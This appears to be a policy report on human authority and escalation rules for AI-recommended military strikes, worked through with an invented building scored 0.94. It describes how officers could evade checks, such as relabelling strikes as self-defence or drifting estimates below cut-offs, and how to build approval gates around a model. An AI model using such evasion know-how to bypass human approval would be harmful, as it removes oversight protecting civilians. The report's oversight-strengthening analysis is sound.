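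Doctrine favours delegating the authority to lower levels of command. NATO wants it held at the lowest practical level unless political or other considerations require the task force commander to keep it. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) favours giving it to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crews. During the campaign against Islamic State, the Pentagon let the task force commander or his deputy approve strikes that had needed higher-level approval. A spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* said that delegating made the force "faster and more agile". However, a more junior officer usually has fewer advisers and sees less of the wider campaign.

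A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for how it is used. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, NATO allows the supported commander to let a forward controller clear weapons for specific engagements, but the commander remains responsible for every weapon used. Commanders also cannot delegate more authority than they have. The American standing rules of engagement, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, let commanders at all levels write rules for their missions, but those rules must comply with their superiors' rules.

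Self-defence is exempt from this system. Under the same standing rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and it would be unreasonable to make them get a general's approval first. But the exemption is also an obvious way around the list, because an officer with no authority to strike a building can call the strike self-defence. When the threat comes from a building that a model has just proposed as a target, someone should have to explain afterwards what the hostile act was.

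### When a delegation ends

A delegation normally ends when its order expires or a new order replaces it, when the holder leaves the post, or when a superior revokes it. Any of these can leave people unsure who is in charge at a given moment.

NATO's rule for restricted targets would work well for delegations of authority. Under that rule, a restriction on attacking a target must state exactly what it limits, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A delegation written the same way would state which attacks it covers, the hour it ends, and who may extend or withdraw it. The end time matters most because the authority then expires even if a superior forgets about the delegation, instead of continuing into a phase of the war for which nobody intended it.

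Authority usually belongs to the post, so at a shift change it passes to the incoming officer. For a few minutes both officers may be present, and both could answer the same recommendation or each could leave it to the other. A logged handover time prevents this, because the outgoing officer decides everything before it and the incoming officer everything after. The incoming officer also needs a list of open questions. If her predecessor asked for a new picture of the building at 02:30 and nobody tells her, she will see a score of 0.94 and no sign that a colleague had doubts. She should also confirm or cancel any approval that nobody has yet carried out, since it is now her job to call off the strike if the facts change.

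Withdrawing authority works only once the people who act on the holder's orders know about it. If a general withdraws a colonel's authority by telephone at 02:50 and tells nobody else, the cell will keep passing the colonel's orders to the aircraft, and the software will keep accepting his approvals. The withdrawal order should also state whether approvals he has already given still stand. Letting them lapse is the safer default, because a general who has lost confidence in the colonel's judgment at 02:50 presumably doubts what the colonel approved at 02:45.

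### Five rights that people confuse

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight requires organisations to explicitly designate people, train them and give them a place in the organisational structure. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, is a framework for high-risk uses of AI in general. For a strike, at least five rights must each be assigned to someone.

In American doctrine, the component commands and the intelligence staff can nominate targets. A nomination means that a person has judged the target worth the staff's time, though it doesn't authorize an attack. If software adds its own detections to the list, no person has made that judgment about them.

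Advisers, including intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers, have a right to be heard before the decision, but the decision-maker may disagree with them. NATO describes its method for estimating collateral damage as an aid to the commander's judgment, not a replacement for it, so the estimate of three deaths is also advice. An AI recommendation should have no higher status than advice.

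Anyone who can approve an attack can also reject it, but many others can reject a target without being able to approve one. An intelligence officer, for example, can stop a strike she has no authority to order by refusing to accept the label "command post". NATO also separates approval from validation, so a validated target may wait for weeks without anyone having permission to attack it. If the screen shows a green tick for both, someone will eventually mistake a validated target for an approved one.

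Many more people should have the right to stop an attack, including the drone operator and the aircrew. Article 57 already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and under NATO doctrine, lower commanders who receive an approved target keep their own legal responsibilities. Any one of these people should be able to stop an attack without having to prove anything first. A mistaken stop usually means a missed opportunity, but it sometimes does more harm, for instance if the target is a missile launcher about to fire, so somebody needs the power to overrule a stop.

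The power to overrule someone else's stop is the one forces are most likely to leave unassigned, because people assume it comes with rank. For example, a colonel who approved a strike might hear the operator call a halt and tell him to carry on. It would be better to give the power to somebody who didn't approve the strike and has less invested in it. If the operator stopped because children walked into the building, that person, whatever their rank, would need evidence that the children had left.

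The same care should apply to overruling a warning from the software. Suppose Maven shows a no-strike zone over the target. Permission to dismiss the warning on the screen does not give a user authority to take the site off the no-strike list or lift a restriction on it. Under NATO's doctrine, if the council or the Supreme Allied Commander put a site on the no-strike list, its removal must be approved, as the Supreme Allied Commander directs, before a planned attack. Only the authority that restricted a target can lift the restriction.

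### Why the lawyer advises

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Under NATO doctrine, commanders are responsible for targeting. Legal advisers review targets, explain the limits on the use of force and may ask for more intelligence. The American staff judge advocate, a commander's senior lawyer, has much the same role.

The commander makes the decision, rather than the lawyer, partly because a commander who could hand it over could avoid responsibility for it afterwards. The lawyer also depends on the commander for part of the judgment, since whether three expected deaths are excessive depends on what destroying the command post would achieve. Legal advice is also only as good as the facts behind it. If the cell tells the lawyer that the building is a command post but leaves out the age of the image, he may correctly advise that a command post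 is a lawful target without knowing that the building may no longer be one.

The weakness is that the officer can listen to an objection and then carry on. Under NATO's doctrine, it is imperative to keep formal records of the decision-making and any advice given. Those records would let an investigator find the ignored warning, but they wouldn't protect the people in the building.

An armed force could go further and require that a formal legal objection send the decision to the next commander up. The lawyer still wouldn't make the decision, but the officer could no longer approve the strike alone, and the objection would pause it until the superior decided. An objection at 02:52 would leave ten minutes to find the superior, explain the case and get an answer.

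Commanders can fairly complain that a cautious lawyer could let every fleeting target escape. The rule should therefore probably define an objection narrowly, as the lawyer's view that the attack would be unlawful on the facts available. A wish for more information would remain ordinary advice. Some officers would still press the lawyer to call his objection a "concern". Others would avoid an objection by not asking, so a second rule should forbid approval until the lawyer has answered. The superior should also hear the objection from the lawyer himself, because the officer who wants the strike should not be the one to summarise the case against it.

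### Whose standard applies in a coalition

In July 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article about 90 seconds in a commander's night. At 02:47 a partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. (The invented example in this report borrows that time and score.) The partner's intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the pattern of life around the target, but the Australian commander has met none of them. An Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise by radio, and the partner's lawyer is on a second radio. The commander asks the Australian lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", improvises a question to check the partner's intelligence, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months afterwards.

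Australian law governs the commander's decision regardless of who built the model. The author objects that the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot. Australia's AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but according to the author it doesn't define an operational standard for such a decision. The author writes that, in practice, Australians deployed with partners work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

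Those standards can differ on points that determine the outcome. Under NATO doctrine, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption for objects. The Pentagon moved closer to its allies' position when it revised its law of war manual in 2023. But Australia has accepted the presumption by treaty, so an Australian officer with doubts about a house has to apply it even if the partner's analysts have already resolved those doubts under a different rule.

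The author proposes that the Australian military publish a matrix with three dimensions:

- targeting phase: surveillance and reconnaissance, target development, acquisition, engagement, or assessment of effects;
- tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive;
- AI role: decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution.

That makes 45 cells, each of which would hold a line of doctrine. The author deliberately leaves them all empty, but two can be filled in as examples. If AI supports deliberate target development, an analyst could reasonably accept or reject its output, since others will examine the target later. If AI recommends and then executes a time-sensitive engagement, whoever accepts the recommendation is ordering the attack, so only the target engagement authority should be able to accept it.

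The article also suggests a second approver for certain AI-recommended strikes, including those based on a partner's recommendation. The unit would fix that person's rank and the longest delay allowed. For the legal officer there is a script of five questions:

1. Can we identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI?
2. Does the proportionality assessment hold?
3. Where did the data come from?
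4. Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would the commander ask with ten more seconds?

Asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, so the script could work only if the staff had most of the answers ready before the recommendation arrived. All of these proposals come from one author and are not doctrine.

A country can also keep its own forces out of a strike. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how "red card holder" teams developed over two decades of air campaigns by NATO or US-led coalitions. If a central US headquarters assigns a target to a Danish jet, for example, the Danish team must approve before the jet attacks. NATO dropped the term from its 2021 doctrine but kept the veto, so a national authority can refuse its country's participation no matter who holds NATO's engagement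 authority.

The red card protects the country that uses it, but not necessarily the people at the target, because the headquarters can offer the same building to another country's aircraft. If the first country refused because the image was 14 months old, the second should be told why, although secrecy may prevent that. It is less clear what a country can withhold if it supplied only the model or the intelligence. NATO's wording covers participation in "specific targeting-related activities", which may include analysts and software, but by 02:47 someone else already has their work. Partners should agree before the operation whether such contributions give a country a veto.

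### A matrix for the invented building

Suppose the building lies in a coalition's area of operations, a partner supplied the model, and the nearest aircraft belongs to a third country. The officer at the screen is the strike director, a colonel. The matrix might look like this:

| Right | Holder at 02:47 | Deputy if the holder can't be reached | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | Duty targeting officer | Assistant targeting officer | May not vet the same target |
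| Advise on the evidence | Senior intelligence officer on shift | On-call intelligence officer at the next headquarters | Must state the age of the newest image |
| Advise on the law | Duty legal adviser | On-call legal adviser at the next headquarters | A formal objection sends the decision to the task force commander |
| Approve or reject | Strike director | Second colonel named in the same order | Only within the order's limits; no answer by 03:02 means no strike |
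| Stop | Anyone handling or watching the strike, including the drone operator and aircrew | None needed | Takes effect at once |
| Overrule a stop | Task force commander | Deputy task force commander | Must hear the reason first; may not have approved the strike |
| Withhold the aircraft | National representative of the country that owns it | Named national alternate | Covers that country's forces only; the coalition can't overrule it |

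If the strike director rejects the building as a target at 02:53, an impatient targeting officer could report her as unreachable and ask her deputy, the second colonel, for approval. The deputy should therefore have authority only after a failed attempt to reach her has been logged, and her rejection should bind him unless new evidence arrives.

### Looking for the gaps

Testing the matrix on awkward cases quickly reveals a gap. Suppose the lawyer objects and the decision goes up to the task force commander, who approves the strike at 02:57. A minute later, the drone operator calls a stop. Only the task force commander may overrule it, but the last column bars him because he approved the strike. That leaves his deputy, who works for him. The order needs another line that either sends the question to the next headquarters or lets the stop stand in this case.

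Other gaps come from what people assume about each other's jobs. The intelligence officer reports the age of the image and assumes that the strike director will ask for a new one if she wants it. The strike director sees the word "vetted" and assumes that the intelligence officer was satisfied. Both have followed the matrix, but nobody has decided whether a 14-month-old image is good enough. A simple exercise can expose this gap by having each of them separately write down who makes that decision and then comparing the answers. In a coalition, the exercise should include the partner's analysts.

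Rank causes a different problem. If the duty legal adviser is a captain and nobody else reviews the target, the only check on a colonel is a subordinate who may need her good opinion. Using more senior lawyers would help a little, but there aren't enough to fill every night shift. A separate line to the legal adviser at the next headquarters would help more. So would compulsory escalation, because the captain would only have to state his view and the colonel would no longer decide the case.

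People can also be given a right without the means to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. The drone operator in the matrix has the right to stop the strike, but if he works on the partner's network and has no direct line to the aircraft, his order reaches the crew after they have released the bomb. Timing a stop from his first word to the crew's acknowledgement would take an afternoon and reveal the delay.

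The hardest gap to find is a right to reject that damages the career of anyone who uses it. Even without a threat, if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation and a call from the general in the morning, officers will learn which answer their superiors prefer. Commanders can check for this by comparing the effort and consequences of each answer for the officer who gives it. They can then ask for the same explanation in both cases and review approvals as often as rejections. The Cove's article ends by reminding readers that courage and integrity are values of the Australian forces, and that "You can say no", but if an officer needs courage to reject a 14-month-old image, her superiors have made rejecting it too hard.

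## Setting the thresholds for escalation

An escalation threshold is a condition, set in advance, that makes escalation compulsory. Officers need less courage to pass a case upward when the rules require it. American forces have used such thresholds for expected civilian harm since the early 2000s, well before Project Maven. But these thresholds do little to catch a mislabeled building, so AI recommendations need their own.

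### Five levels of collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method for forecasting civilian harm. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a revised edition from July 2024, so some details of the method may have changed.

The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that it is valid under the rules of engagement. If either confirmation is missing, the analysis stops. The analyst then marks out a hazard area around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the staff can plan the attack within that level's restrictions. If there are any, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which allows fewer weapons and so gives a smaller hazard area.

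At level 1 the hazard area is large enough for almost any American non-nuclear weapon, so a low estimate puts no restriction on the attack. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, and level 3 a particular weapon and fuze. Level 4 generally requires a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target, where earth or walls absorb the fragments. When the estimate is low at the first three levels, someone standing unprotected in the open outside the hazard area can still be seriously wounded, but the chance is less than 10 per cent.

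If civilians are still at risk after level 4, the analyst estimates casualties at level 5. Dual-use targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes, always go to level 5. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists three factors in the estimate: the affected area, the density of people there, and a multiplier for the share of them the weapon would hurt. In an invented example, 6,000 square feet of nearby housing with two people per 1,000 square feet at night holds 12 people, and a multiplier of 0.25 gives an estimate of three casualties. If the analyst assumed twice as many people at night, the estimate would double, even though the actual number of people there was the same.

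The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present this figure as a precise count. It leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. On 17 March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were in the building and wouldn't have approved it if he had, Defense Daily reported. A casualty threshold couldn't have protected these civilians, because nobody had counted them.

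### Protected sites and sensitive targets

Other thresholds depend on the type of place. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places that have a civilian function and are legally protected from attack. The list's more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. The less sensitive one includes housing, markets and, according to the Joint Staff briefing, facilities whose function is unknown. An unidentified building therefore starts out as protected, and changing that requires evidence.

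A site loses its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but the regional commander or an authorised designee has to approve the change in status before anyone attacks the site. Hospitals are normally also entitled to a warning and time to comply. If a clinic stands inside an enemy base, analysts must assume it is still a clinic unless someone confirms otherwise.

Restricted targets are valid military targets that commanders have protected from certain kinds of attack, for example because the enemy's radio traffic from the site provides useful intelligence. Each entry on the restricted list states the reason and who may approve an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep this list separate from the no-strike list. Software that marks sites on both lists the same way would hide the difference between a site that needs a particular officer's permission and a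 site that nobody may attack while it remains protected.

A target is "sensitive" if the expected civilian harm, political consequences or other serious effects of an attack exceed limits set for the operation, for example because the effects would cross a border. A target is also automatically sensitive if its casualty estimate exceeds the civilian casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. In 2009, sensitive targets needed approval from the president or the defence secretary. The 2015 text allows them to delegate that power.

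### The rise and fall of the casualty cut-off

The cut-off originated in a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found him getting into a car. Peter Gersten, who then headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a lawyer at Central Command forbade the shot because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Omar drove away and the drone lost him. Some months later, the command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. The cut-off permitted strikes as much as it restrained them, because a commander could fire without further argument if the limit was six and the camera showed four.

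The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. Above the limit, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

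In practice, the higher authority may not have been much of an obstacle. As a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". The review may have been a formality, or Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case. Either way, having to make his case to Austin may have discouraged weaker requests.

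The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful, a spokesman said. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argues that a limit of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and prolongs a war, and that this gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch sees value in a limit because it forces commanders to discuss acceptable harm before a campaign starts. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm, though armed forces may also choose lower limits when fighting is lighter.

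A more basic problem is that the estimates behind the cut-offs may be wrong. If strikes predicted to kill three people usually kill nine, a cut-off of five won't stop many of the strikes it should. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, said that the military doesn't check predicted deaths against actual ones, and that his team used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. A Pentagon spokesman said that it is generally impractical to produce statistics isolating the effect of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who helped write a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that the Pentagon needs such statistics because predictions and outcomes differ. Comparing the two could help commanders as well as civilians. A second Defense Daily article reports the argument that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, while correcting underestimates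 would reveal dangers they had missed.

The Israeli military reportedly loosened its limits on strikes in Gaza within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Mid-ranking officers were given authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if an attack put up to 20 civilians at risk. This allowed them to attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours. The account comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, which Reuters summarised in *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, published by GMA Network. According to Nukta, the investigation also found that the military assessed the risk to civilians with a "crude statistical model".

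Gaza's limit of 20 is lower than the 30 of 2003, but comparing limits means little without considering the value of the target. Gersten's 30 was for bin Laden, while Gaza's 20 covered "relatively low level" Hamas officials, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Airwars also documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This is consistent with a loose limit but doesn't show whether officers kept to it, because the limit applied to expected rather than actual deaths.

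The Israeli army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement, and told the newspaper that its methods had consistently been lawful and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, JTA reported. A cut-off only determines who has to judge whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, so it can't settle the legal dispute. Killing two civilians to destroy a single rifle could be excessive, and an attack expected to kill more than the cut-off could be lawful if the military advantage was great enough.

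### Triggers for a doubtful label

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. A casualty estimate is a poor defence against this mistake because it relies on the target's identification. Analysts count the people in nearby civilian buildings and any civilians inside a dual-use target. If the target has been identified as purely a command post, they don't count its occupants as civilians. If a family actually lives there, the estimate includes the neighbours but not the family.

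AI recommendations therefore need escalation triggers based on doubt about the label. The easiest trigger to define is old data, since the 2015 instruction already has a limit. Imagery used for a collateral damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. The age limit for the label itself should depend on how quickly the target can change, so it should be shorter for a headquarters, which can move overnight, than for a bridge.

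Partner-supplied data is a problem when the officer's own staff can't inspect it. The Cove proposes flagging a recommendation if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if someone recently updated the model. The flag wouldn't stop the strike, but it would change the paperwork and trigger a review afterwards. That review would help the force learn from its mistakes, but it would come too late for anyone harmed by a mistaken strike. If the partner won't show its evidence, the flag should send the recommendation to a reviewer before the strike.

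An update can change a model's error rate, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Lawyers are debating whether an update also requires a new legal review of the system. The armed force may not have chosen the change. In the dispute over Claude, for example, the model's supplier faced removal from government systems. A cautious unit could temporarily run both versions and escalate every case where they disagree. It should also escalate a sample of cases where they agree, since both versions can make the same mistake.

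Cases unlike the test data are harder to detect. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts older software that follows fixed rules with newer systems that extract statistical patterns from large datasets. A newer system may have learned to recognise command posts from desert compounds and then have to classify a block of flats. Its score won't necessarily fall when the case is unfamiliar. The trigger for escalation therefore has to come from another source, such as a list of the terrain, sensors and target types that testers have covered. Any case involving something not on the list goes to a reviewer.

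Disagreement between sources should also trigger escalation, provided that staff count the sources properly. An intelligence report and a model's output aren't independent if both rely on the same photograph. A source that contradicts the label matters more than one that doesn't address it, so one recent report of children at the address should be enough for escalation even if three older reports mention a headquarters.

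An adviser's objection doesn't need a numerical threshold to trigger escalation. The rule for a lawyer's formal objection can also cover an intelligence officer who believes the evidence doesn't support the label. Without this rule, the officer who wants the strike could decide that the objection isn't serious enough to escalate.

These cases should go to different people depending on what is in doubt. If the doubt is about harm, someone with higher authority should decide how much is acceptable. Doubts about facts should go to an independent reviewer who can open the files and ask for a new image, because a general probably knows less about the building than the analyst does.

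### Why 0.94 may not mean 94 per cent

A seemingly simpler rule, such as escalating every recommendation with a confidence score below 0.95, works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. To test a score of 0.94, a unit collects past recommendations with similar scores and checks what each building really was. If only 400 of 500 buildings identified as command posts were command posts, the chance of a wrong target is 20 per cent, not the 6 per cent that the score implies.

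A calibrated model can lose its calibration when a force moves it to a new place. Suppose that half the buildings in the test were command posts and that the score of 0.94 was accurate there. If the force then uses the model in a city where only one candidate in 20 is a command post, a score of 0.94 will be right only about 45 per cent of the time, even if the model still distinguishes the two kinds of building just as well. (The odds of 94 to 6 fall by a factor of 19, to about 0.82 to 1.) Ordinary buildings are so common in the city that they receive more than half of the scores of 0.94.

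To be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate is below 2 per cent, a unit needs to check about 150 cases and find no errors. It would need that many for each important kind of case, because a model can be accurate on average and still do badly on one kind, such as old images of city buildings. The unit also needs to know the truth about each case, which is hard to establish if a bomb has destroyed the building and nobody visits the site.

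Even a perfectly calibrated score can't show whether an attack is proportionate, because it measures only how likely the building is to be a command post. It doesn't include the three civilians, the clinic or the advantage of destroying the post, so a score of 0.99 would not make an excessive attack lawful.

### A simple rule for escalation

Review takes time, and a commander needs some way to decide when it is worth the delay. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong, c the share of errors that review catches, L the loss from a wrong strike, and D the cost of delay. The rule is to escalate when:

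p × c × L > D

Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it is p × (1 − c) × L from the errors that the reviewer misses, plus D from the delay. Review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes, which gives the rule above. D should also include the loss from good strikes that reviewers cancel by mistake.

Suppose review catches half of all errors (c = 0.5) and a wrong strike is 100 times as bad as a typical delay (L = 100, D = 1). The threshold is then p = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 2%. If the score of 0.94 is calibrated, p is 6% and the case goes to review. If nobody has tested the calibration, p is unknown and the officer can't use the rule to justify skipping review.

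Testers can measure p and c, at least roughly, but L and D are value judgments, because no experiment can show that a wrong strike is 100 times as bad as a delay. A commander whose soldiers are under attack would probably set D higher, and a family living near the target would set L higher. L may also include damage to the campaign, since the Pentagon manual that Aftergood described warns of "negative strategic repercussions" from careless target development. A senior commander should therefore set both values in writing before the operation, when nobody has a particular target in mind.

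The rule must never replace the legal duty to verify a target. If a target is fleeting and the commander raises D to 20, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and the rule no longer requires review even if the target has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. But Article 57 still requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the Joint Staff briefing defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate. The calculation can only add a reviewer to a case that has already met the legal requirements, and can't excuse missing evidence or authorise a strike.

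### Enough people to review

An escalation threshold works only if a reviewer is free to take the case. Suppose Maven produces 1,000 recommendations an hour, the rate officials have claimed for it, and 2 per cent of them, or 20 an hour, escalate. If each case takes six minutes, one reviewer clears 10 an hour, and the queue grows by 10 every hour. After three hours, 30 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait three hours for review.

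Two reviewers can clear exactly 20 cases an hour, which leaves no slack. Cases arrive every three minutes on average but unevenly, and time lost in a quiet spell can't be recovered in a busy one, so the queue tends to grow. Three reviewers are busy two-thirds of the time. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around six minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2 minutes 40 seconds. Roughly one case in six would wait longer than six minutes, which is serious when the window for the strike is 15 minutes. A fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to about half a minute.

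Actual demand may be much lower. US forces struck about 14 targets an hour during Epic Fury, and escalating 2 per cent of those would produce about one case every three and a half hours. The software must have produced more recommendations than there were strikes, but probably far fewer than 1,000 an hour around the clock. The share of recommendations that trigger escalation matters as much as the pace. If 30 per cent of 1,000 hourly recommendations rely on old images, 300 cases an hour would escalate, and 30 reviewers would have to work without a pause to keep up.

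Commanders can't quickly add qualified reviewers. The American course in collateral damage estimation alone lasts five days, and reviewers also need to know the area. If commanders tell the existing reviewers to work faster, and they then catch a quarter of the errors instead of half, c falls to 0.25 and the threshold in the formula rises to 4 per cent. Fewer recommendations would then be reviewed because the reviews had got worse. It would be better to slow the flow of recommendations until the reviewers catch up, even if that means losing some targets.

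### How thresholds fail

The most obvious way escalation can fail is that nobody answers by the deadline, in which case there should be no strike. Treating silence as consent after five minutes, or returning the decision to the person who escalated it, would remove the check at the busiest times, when mistakes are most likely. Some officers will propose such rules and may cite the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who say that the collateral damage method shouldn't be the sole reason to delay fire on a legal military target. But that assumes the target is legal, which is in doubt when the label triggers the review.

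Short deadlines also make the estimate less reliable. For urgent targets, a forward controller or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. Under the instruction, this is a degraded mode with more risk, and a certified analyst must be in the approval chain. Units should therefore be more cautious about a doubtful label when they are relying on a field estimate, even though time pressure will push them toward less caution.

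Self-defence is exempt from these thresholds, as it is from the limits on who may approve a strike, and officers could misuse the exemption in the same way. The next headquarters should therefore review every self-defence strike afterwards and track their number. If the share of strikes recorded as self-defence doubles in the week after commanders tighten a threshold, someone should find out whether the enemy is acting differently or officers are just recording similar strikes differently.

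Staff can also avoid a threshold by changing the weapon or the aircraft. The 2015 method doesn't require a formal estimate for tank guns, or for many rockets and guns that aircraft fire directly at a target. In Afghanistan in 2009, the rules for approving a strike depended on the nationality of the aircraft, according to the Joint Staff briefing. Triggers about the label should therefore apply to the recommendation itself, so a case stays escalated whichever aircraft the staff choose.

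Estimates can drift to just below the limit without anyone lying. An analyst can change the result by choosing whether to measure to the nearest building or the weakest one, deciding that a wall shields a house, or using a lower figure for people at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander their assumptions. A reviewer can look for this drift across many strikes. If the cut-off is 20 and a unit has 60 estimates of 19 or 20 but only two of 21 or 22, something is lowering the estimates.

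An estimate that drops below the escalation limit during planning may have an innocent explanation, because the method encourages planners to reduce harm until the estimate is acceptable. The reviewer should check what changed between the first estimate and the last. Using a smaller bomb reduces the danger to the neighbours, but assuming that fewer of them are at home reduces only the estimate. If an estimate falls below the limit only because someone revised an assumption, the case should still be escalated. The same should apply if someone reruns the model until it produces a passing score.

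Finally, many small strikes can do great harm without any of them triggering a review. With a cut-off of five, ten strikes with an estimate of three each would put 30 civilians at risk without reaching a senior officer. With the limit of 20 reported for Gaza, five strikes could put 100 at risk. AI makes this worse if it lengthens the list of low-level targets. (The Cove notes that Israel's military says its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it".) Errors add up in the same way. A thousand strikes, each with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong target, would hit about ten wrong targets, even though each strike was below the 2 per cent threshold.

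A commander can set a threshold for total expected deaths from all strikes in a district over a day or a week, and require higher approval for every further strike once the total reaches it. Reviewers can also examine a random sample of recommendations that did not trigger escalation. If several errors in the sample come from the same faulty source, such as an outdated map, every pending recommendation that relies on that source should be escalated.

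### The building at 02:47

Suppose that the order for the operation contains these thresholds and that a partner supplied the model. The results for the invented building would be:

| Trigger | Threshold | The building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the newest image | 90 days; 180 with a waiver | 14 months | Escalate; no waiver available |
| Partner's model or data | Own staff can't inspect the evidence | Partner hasn't opened its files | Escalate |
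| Changed model | Fewer than 150 checked cases since the update | Nobody on shift knows the date of the update | Escalate until someone finds out |
| Chance of a wrong target | Above 2% | 6% if the score is calibrated | Escalate |
| Civilian casualty cut-off | Set for the operation | Estimate of three | Escalate if the cut-off is zero, but not if it is 20 or 30 |
| Adviser's objection | Any formal objection | None so far | No effect yet |

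The clinic 180 metres away is on the no-strike list, so nobody may attack it. It affects the estimate only if it lies inside the chosen weapon's hazard area, which the analyst has to check.

With three reviewers on duty and an average wait, one of them opens the case just before 02:50. By 02:56 the reviewer has read the file and found, as the analyst did, that nobody knows what has happened in the building during the past 14 months. Sending the file to a more senior officer won't help, because that officer would have the same information. The reviewer asks for a drone. If it can photograph the building by 02:58, the strike director has four minutes to look at the new image, get a new estimate and decide. If it can't arrive until 03:10, the recommendation lapses at 03:02, and the drone keeps flying so that any later recommendation can start from a current image.

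## Building a system that cannot act without a valid approval

Suppose the drone reaches the building in time. Its picture, taken at 02:58, shows antennas on the roof, army vehicles in the yard and no sign of a family, and the strike director now wants to approve the attack. The approval gate must ensure the bomb can't fall without her approval.

### Who can propose, who can decide and what can act

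A gate splits the power to attack into three parts. The model's network account can only write proposals. The strike director can sign a decision. A separate program, the release service, holds the only credentials for sending attack orders to aircraft.

Civilian software already separates approving an action from the power to carry it out. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes systems in which the approval application holds the credentials and the reviewer works only through the application. A reviewer in a hurry can't skip the checks, because she doesn't have the credentials to act directly.

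For the invented building, the sequence would be:

1. At 02:47 the model writes its proposal, with the coordinates, the label, the score and the sources.
2. The staff add a weapon, a collateral damage estimate and the new picture. Every change creates a new version, and the system freezes the version that goes to the strike director.
3. At 03:00 she signs her approval of that version with a digital key that only she holds, typically on a smart card with a PIN.
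4. The release service checks the approval.
5. If every check passes, the service sends the order and marks the approval as used, so that nobody can attach it to a second attack. If any check fails, nothing goes out and the staff see which one it was.

At step 4, the service first checks that the signature came from a known person's key. It then checks her role against the duty roster. The previous strike director's card may still open the room's door, but the roster no longer lists him, so his approval fails. Next, the service checks that the strike is within the scope of her order. If the order covers command posts in this district with an estimate of up to five deaths, a strike on one with an estimate of three deaths passes. Finally, the service checks that the approval, which in this case lasts until 03:02, hasn't expired. If the case triggered an escalation threshold, the service should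 also look for the reviewer's decision.

A program can check scope only if someone has written the limits as numbers or categories. Palantir's *Target Selection Standard*, part of the company's published data model for defence customers, has fields for the maximum location error, in metres, and the maximum age of the intelligence, in seconds. The 90-day limit on imagery would be entered as 7,776,000 seconds, and the original picture of the building would far exceed it. The service could also run checks that officers have no time for. NDTV reported that some targeting experts hope for software that automatically compares targets with public websites such as Google Maps, with a human reviewing any anomalies.

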